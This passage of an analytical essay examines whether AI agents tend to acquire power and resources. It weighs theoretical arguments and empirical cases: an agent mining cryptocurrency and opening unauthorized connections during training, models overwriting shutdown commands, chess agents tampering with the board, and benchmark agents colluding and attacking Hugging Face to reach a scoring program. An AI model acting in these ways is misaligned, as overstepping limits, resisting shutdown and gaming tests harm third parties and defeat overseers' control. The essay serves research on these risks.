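Acquiring a resource may not change an agent's POWER, because POWER already reflects what the agent could do after acquiring it. Suppose an agent is in a room with four cells and can pick up a key, which it then keeps, that opens a second room with five more. Let γ be close to 1. If rewards depend only on the agent's position, its POWER is 9/10 both before and after it takes the key, because it could already get to all nine cells. Its POWER falls to 4/5 only if someone removes the key before the agent takes it. The agent needs the key to reach the best cell five times in nine.

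If every combination of position and key has its own reward, the agent could settle in any of 13 states, four without the key and nine with it. Its POWER is then 13/14 before it takes the key and drops to 9/10 afterward, even though taking the key is optimal nine times in thirteen. A resource within easy reach counts toward POWER before the agent acquires it.

### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

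In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a more general result that doesn't depend on discounted rewards or on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's rules for regions. His agent faces a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A strategy for the whole tree yields a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

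The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is random. Tarsney requires only that the distribution treat all outcomes alike, that it give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and that the agent almost surely cares about something. He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence, each of which has to hold for every distribution of this kind. Given a choice between two options, one of which offers more power:

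- *weak* convergence means that the agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more power;
- *strict* convergence means that it is more likely to;
- *absolute* convergence means that it does so with probability 1.

If one set of lotteries contains everything in the other and something more, the result is strict convergence. For example, suppose one option lets the agent choose between A and B, and the other lets it choose among A, B and C. A third of the time, C is the best outcome and the agent takes the larger set. Otherwise the two options are equally good and it flips a coin, so it takes the larger set with probability 2/3. But if the larger set has any disadvantage, however small, the agent takes it only when it wants C, so the probability falls to about 1/3 and the agent no longer takes the larger set most of the time. Tarsney accepts that one real option rarely if ever includes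 everything in another, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

Absolute convergence requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose an agent without money can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 50%, with 25% for each of the others, while an agent with money can raise its chosen outcome to 80%, with 10% for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes does better with money and would take some risk to get it. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, money raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.8, so it would accept up to a 37.5% chance of ending up with nothing. If it values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, its expected value rises only from 0.75 to 0.9, and it would accept a risk of up to about 17%.

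Tarsney suggests that resources such as money, energy or computing power might widen an agent's choices in every direction, but he calls this connection "a bit more tenuous" than the one for survival. A dead agent has only one lottery left, which a living agent could also get by doing nothing. The corresponding claim about money, that it helps with any end whatever, is false for an agent whose goal is to keep its account empty.

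### Where power has no ranking, and where predictions sharpen

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of decision trees by power can predict what random agents prefer. For example, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it triple the weight of one outcome, giving that outcome a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12.

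| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Triples the weight of one |
|---|---|---|
| Content with nine outcomes, dislikes one | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Wants one outcome, indifferent among the rest | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent prefers the power to prevent, and the second prefers the power to promote. The tree contains no information about which agent is more likely to exist. POWER ranks every pair of states, but only after the modeler has chosen a distribution over reward functions.

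The problem shrinks if one of the options gives the agent *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be worth more to any agent, and near-absolute power is worth nearly as much. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.99 to an agent, a failed attempt is worth 0, and its present prospects are worth 0.3. The agent should try if its chance of success is above about 30%. If its present prospects are worth 0.9, the chance must be above about 91%. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of controlling nearly everything. It may be of little help in understanding agents in a world of many powers like the present one, where even the strongest can't hope for such control and trying to get it is dangerous.

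Having such power also doesn't always come at others' expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that the group will accept whatever toppings anyone suggests, so each friend has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and won't give way, he expects power to be at least partly competitive, but he leaves the conditions for this to future work.

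### How strong is the bias?

Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, supposes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a superintelligent agent named Sia has randomly selected desires. He uses a low threshold, counting an act as convergent if Sia's probability of choosing it is above 1/n, where n is the number of available acts. He finds that rational choice favors acts that leave less to chance, keep Sia's desires from changing, or allow more choices later. He finds no such bias toward survival, self-improvement, better technology or acquiring resources.

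One reason is that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first delays the delivery. Some people have told him that a superintelligence could acquire resources at low cost. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the claim that costs are low already assumes something about Sia's desires.

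The bias toward more choices may favor seeking power, but attempts to gain power can fail, and the bias against chance then favors not seeking it. In a comment on a draft of his paper, Gallow writes that he has no idea which bias will be stronger in a given decision.

A small example shows that either can. Suppose Sia can go left and choose between two outcomes. If she goes right, she succeeds with probability s and then chooses among three outcomes, and otherwise she ends up with a fourth. All six utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Sia prefers the left unless both utilities there are below the value of going right, so the probability that going right is rational is

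$$P(\text{right}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(sM + (1-s)F)^2\bigr] = \tfrac{3}{5}s^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}s(1-s) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-s)^2,$$

where M is the highest utility of the three and F is the utility of failing. If success is certain, this is 60%. At s = 0.9 it is about 56%, and at s = 0.5 only 42%. Going right is the better bet for a random agent only if the attempt succeeds more than about 75% of the time, and this is before adding any penalty for failure.

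Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute one of the biases Gallow finds. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow also objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, but so is the ability to dance without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his own results, though elementary, also show that agents will take risks to gain power. This reply is fair when one set of options surrounds the other. It is weaker for resources, because someone must first show that the resource widens the agent's choices in every direction.

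### From a tendency to a catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that often go by the same name. The first is that some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue them. The third is that agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim, while Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the first claim requires an account of what it means to promote a goal.

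In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as different stages of counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that entering it is at least as good as staying out for most reward functions. Replacing shutdown with Dreamland has the same effect as splitting L into nine states in the one-against-three example.

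Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If they would instead recognize that all its states are nearly equivalent, then counting states was never a good guide to their behavior.

If the agent's rewards vary freely over Dreamland's states, Turner could accept the first horn, as he does for a Pac-Man with enough distinguishable ways to be dead. But people want agents with goals in the outside world, and an agent that wants to sell products has no reason to prefer one Dreamland state to another, so the second horn is the serious problem for the agents that matter in practice.

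Thorstad's other main objection concerns rearranged goals. He considers a man who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values only the first. If all four values are different, there are 24 ways to assign them to the outcomes, and in 18 of these the man prefers a crime. But his upbringing and capacity to learn could not easily have produced most of those rearrangements, so he isn't lucky to be decent. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the count without making him any more dangerous. In his earlier paper, Thorstad likewise argues that rearranging a good reward function into many bad ones shows only that designers must use judgment, not that they will fail.

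Tarsney offers a partial reply. He uses random goals to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, and says explicitly that he hasn't argued that real systems will have goals anything like random ones. If people were that ignorant about the first superintelligent agent, even a 50% chance that it would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, but Thorstad would deny that they are that ignorant.

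Turner and Tadepalli give a different reply, that a useful general agent is one people can direct to many tasks. Users can then rearrange its goals in practice, since each request gives it a new target. But the requests people make are a small and atypical selection from all the rearrangements in an orbit. Most of them replace one task with another, and a proof that counts every rearrangement equally can't show how many of those tasks would be easier with more money or computing power.

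## Do trained agents that sample their actions acquire resources?

Counting reward functions can suggest that money or computing power would help with many tasks, but an agent also has to find a way to get them during training. Because policy gradient methods strengthen only behavior the agent has tried, its chance of learning to gather resources depends heavily on its initial action probabilities.

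### The odds of finding one sequence

Suppose an agent has four actions at each step, and one particular sequence of 20 actions gets it a resource. If it picks uniformly at random, the probability that it performs this sequence in a given run is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{20} \approx 9.1 \times 10^{-13},$$

or about one in a trillion. Now suppose that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict human text, already gives the right action a probability of 0.9 at every step. The probability of the whole sequence is then 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

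| Probability of the right action at each step | Probability of the whole sequence | Average number of runs until the first success | Chance of at least one success in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 trillion | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| 0.5 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.05 million | 61% |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 1,250 | Almost certain |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 8 | Almost certain |

Many different sequences usually lead to the same result, which improves the odds. If a billion of them led to the resource, even the uniform agent would get it about once in 1,100 runs.

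The starting probability also affects how strongly training reinforces the sequence. Treat the whole sequence as a single option with its own softmax score *h*. Let *p* be its probability, *R* its reward and *R*₀ the average reward of everything else the agent might do. The expected reward is J = pR + (1 − p)R₀, and its slope with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h} = p(1-p)(R - R_0).$$

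If the sequence earns a reward 1 higher than the alternatives, the slope is about 0.11 for the pretrained agent and 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ for the uniform one. Raising the uniform agent's reward to a million would still leave the slope below 10⁻⁶. This slope is an average over all possible runs, and almost none of them would contain the sequence.

The formula also applies to pointless behavior. If a detour leaves the reward unchanged, R equals R₀ and the slope is zero. A single update may strengthen a pointless action that happened to come before a high reward, but these effects cancel out over many runs.

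### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Even when training does strengthen a way of getting resources, the agent need not be pursuing reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash in. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but training has not yet strengthened a tendency to press it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward.

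One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favors reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but didn't produce people who mainly pursue it.

He also explains why theorems about convergence to an optimal policy don't settle the question. Under their assumptions, an agent would learn of a highly rewarding drug on the other side of the world and travel there to take it. But it would have to explore enough to learn of the drug, and a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

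Reinforcement learning practitioners reply that Turner's title conflates the learning algorithm with the policy it produces. The algorithm adjusts a network's parameters to increase reward, as the textbooks say, but the policy may pursue something else. The practitioners also point out that some agents, such as AlphaZero, choose moves by searching for outcomes that score well, so their target is reward or a close substitute. This reply resolves much of the disagreement, since Turner's claim covers only policy gradient methods without planning. He also says he hasn't analyzed how starting from a pretrained language model affects his claim.

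None of this rules out resource acquisition. A robot that values clean rooms for their own sake could still use money for cleaning supplies. Turner himself relies on instrumental convergence when he argues that such a robot would refuse to press its own reward button because the resulting changes might stop it from cleaning. His collaborator Quintin Pope adds that the robot would probably want to control the button for the same reason, in which case it would be seeking power without seeking reward.

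*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments that trained language models in four games with built-in loopholes, including one that allowed tampering with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This fits both Turner's view and his critics', since training reinforces the use of a loophole once an agent has found it, whether or not the agent has any concept of reward. However, the researchers put the loopholes there for the models to find, and exploiting one is different from gaining money or computing power.

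### What a fixed set of tokens can reach

A language model by itself only extends text. Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that it becomes part of an agent when a user gives it an objective, it writes a plan, and software carries out the plan and reports the results. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the agent ROME, describes the same arrangement in training, where software also scores the record of each episode and uses the score to update the model.

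The tokens are the same in each row of the following table, but their effects are very different. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to contain a program's effects.

| Where the model's text goes | What the text can change |
|---|---|
| A file that nobody reads | The file |
| A command line in a sealed sandbox | Files and running programs inside the sandbox |
| A command line with internet access | Any outside computer that accepts its requests |
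| The same, with login or payment details | Accounts, purchases and rented servers |

The rows differ only in their transition function. With a command line, the model can also write new programs, which keep running while it writes nothing. A 200-token program that acts once a second takes 86,400 actions a day.

AlphaGo could only place stones, but some game-playing agents can do more than make legal moves. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming AI, describes an experiment in which language-model agents played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The agents' interface let them alter the board, which the rules of chess don't allow. They occasionally did so in their own favor, especially when the experimenters had told them that they couldn't win by normal play.

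So the objection that no course of action leads to more resources fails for a language model with a command line, internet access and enough permissions.

### What would count as evidence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents would acquire resources across many different goals. It is easy to confuse with the weaker claims that an agent's action space allows it to acquire resources, or that an agent has actually done so.

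The total number of cases can't establish this stronger claim, because it doesn't show how the cases are spread across goals. Suppose researchers give an agent 200 unrelated goals, run it 50 times on each, and find that it takes resources nobody offered it in 200 of the 10,000 runs, or 2%. There might be one case for each goal, which would make the behavior rare but general. But all 200 cases could also come from four goals, with the agent taking resources in every run for those goals and never for the other 196.

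If the agent takes extra money or computing power as often on tasks where they are useless as on tasks where they would help, it probably isn't taking them as a means to its goal.

### Unrequested mining during training

The ROME report describes how a team affiliated with Alibaba trained an agent on more than a million recorded runs, mostly for programming and similar computer work. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts to reach internal networks from the training servers, along with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over multiple runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

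The model's logs showed that the agent itself had used some of the servers' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and, in the most striking case, had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. No prompt included instructions to do either, and the tasks didn't require it.

This is good evidence that an agent's action space allowed it to take over computing power and that it did so, because the evidence comes from two separate records, the firewall's and the training system's, instead of from what a model said it would do. It also shows that the interface designers have in mind can differ from the real one. The team had built a system to restrict each sandbox's network access, but the agent's commands had effects outside the intended boundary.

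But the evidence is a self-report, and *Let It Flow*'s account of the incident doesn't specify how many episodes involved mining or what the agent's tasks were at the time. Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), presents the incident as an escape, which suggests an intention that logs of commands can't establish.

It isn't clear that the mining was a means to anything. The team calls the incidents "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but gives no evidence that mining raised the agent's reward. If it didn't, then by the formula above, training would not have systematically strengthened it. The agent may have reproduced something it had read, since public text contains many accounts of people mining on other people's servers. Or the mining may have helped in some way the team didn't report. Comparing tasks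 where money or computing power is useful with tasks where it isn't would help decide between these explanations.

Axios reports that the researchers responded by tightening restrictions on the model. They also created training tasks with similar temptations, and example runs in which the agent completes the task safely.

### Tests that measure something close to resources

Experiments usually look for power-seeking indirectly, and one common stand-in, according to *Lessons from a Chimp*, is resistance to being switched off. In one experiment, models received a shutdown request partway through a series of math problems and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a criticism of such findings by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who suggest that the models may be responding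 to conflicting instructions instead of pursuing a goal of their own. A model told to finish its problems and also to shut down can't do both, so its choice may show only which instruction it gave more weight.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ask whether reinforcement learning makes such behavior more common. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers have released copies from many points in its training. That training has three stages:

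- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favor the better of two answers.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it produces its own answers and software checks them, for example by running tests on its code.

Each copy of the model responded in writing to the same 76 scenarios from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. Another language model, GPT-4o, then scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental goals, and the researchers counted responses that scored at least 0.5.

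| Point in training | Responses counted, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as a rise during DPO and early reinforcement learning, followed by a fall. The fall is fairly convincing, because between SFT and the final model, 13 scenarios stopped producing a counted response and only 3 started to. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rise during early reinforcement learning is much less clear, since most of the increase came with DPO and the peak at step 200 is well above the measurements on either side.

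The size of the fall also depends on the cutoff. The share of counted responses dropped by more than half, but the average score dropped by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the share also fell with more reinforcement learning, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end, but it was higher than the smaller model's share at both points.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct math or code gives a model little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone. They also cite research suggesting that this kind of training mainly raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce. This matches the odds calculated above.

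This study can't show whether an agent would acquire resources. The models had no tools, so nothing they wrote could gain them money or computing power. The benchmark's six categories include hacking, making copies of oneself and avoiding shutdown, but none is simply about gathering resources. Some scenarios also invite the behavior. In one, an AI system organizing a climate conference is asked how it would handle skeptics who might disrupt it, including any steps that people might not notice right away. Such wording doesn't seem to explain the fall, though, because the difference between SFT and the final model stayed the same when the researchers statistically removed a pattern associated with harmful wording.

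The scoring is also uncertain. When a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether responses should count, it agreed with GPT-4o in about 69% of cases on average, and in only 55% at step 200.

The software also always chose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, which can hide rare behavior. If a model would write a plan to copy itself in one of every hundred random samples, this test might never reveal it, yet over a million uses with random sampling it would produce about 10,000 such plans.

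### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a much larger incident. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into target programs through specified weaknesses. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

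Along the way, agents gained internet access, login credentials and the use of someone else's computing environment, so their action space allowed them to acquire resources.

METR also looked at why agents joined the attack. An AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged the reasons that appeared in their written reasoning. An agent could have more than one reason.

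| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scores the tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

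When the same system assigned each agent one main reason, that reason was the scoring program for around 60% and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. All other reasons, including infrastructure, made up only about a tenth. So most of the agents that sought credentials or infrastructure apparently did so as a means to something else, which is how Omohundro and Bostrom describe resource acquisition. METR cautions that its staff didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Agents also often joined the attack to look for anything useful, without a clear idea of how it would help.

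The resources weren't necessary. Agents had worked out answers that the scoring program would accept, and METR believes that they could have passed by submitting them. They didn't because they wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had obtained the answers. Their behavior therefore depended on what they expected to happen, as in the models of the coffee robot and the magic box.

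The benchmark itself encouraged agents to look for shortcuts. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually working on impossible tasks.

The numbers also show how sharing changes the odds of finding something. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were probably a small minority. But of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Suppose each agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a useful method. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one discovers it is

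$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%.$$

If one agent finds a method and tells the others, they can all use it, even if almost none of them would have found it alone. The method can therefore be far more common in a large group than we would predict from a single agent's odds of finding it.

Some of the behavior doesn't fit the usual list of instrumental goals well. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the results. In several cases the agent reasoned that its chances were already close to zero, so this is at most weak evidence against self-preservation, and no evidence for it. At least one agent declined to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious. Agents with the same means can therefore behave differently, although METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what they did.

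The incident doesn't show that agents acquire resources across many goals. The agents had different targets, but they were all trying to pass tasks on the same benchmark. About 95% of them ran on one research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They also read messages and took on assignments from one another, so as evidence about agents in general, their behavior is closer to one observation than to 700. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning had rewarded anything similar. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why so many followed the first few.
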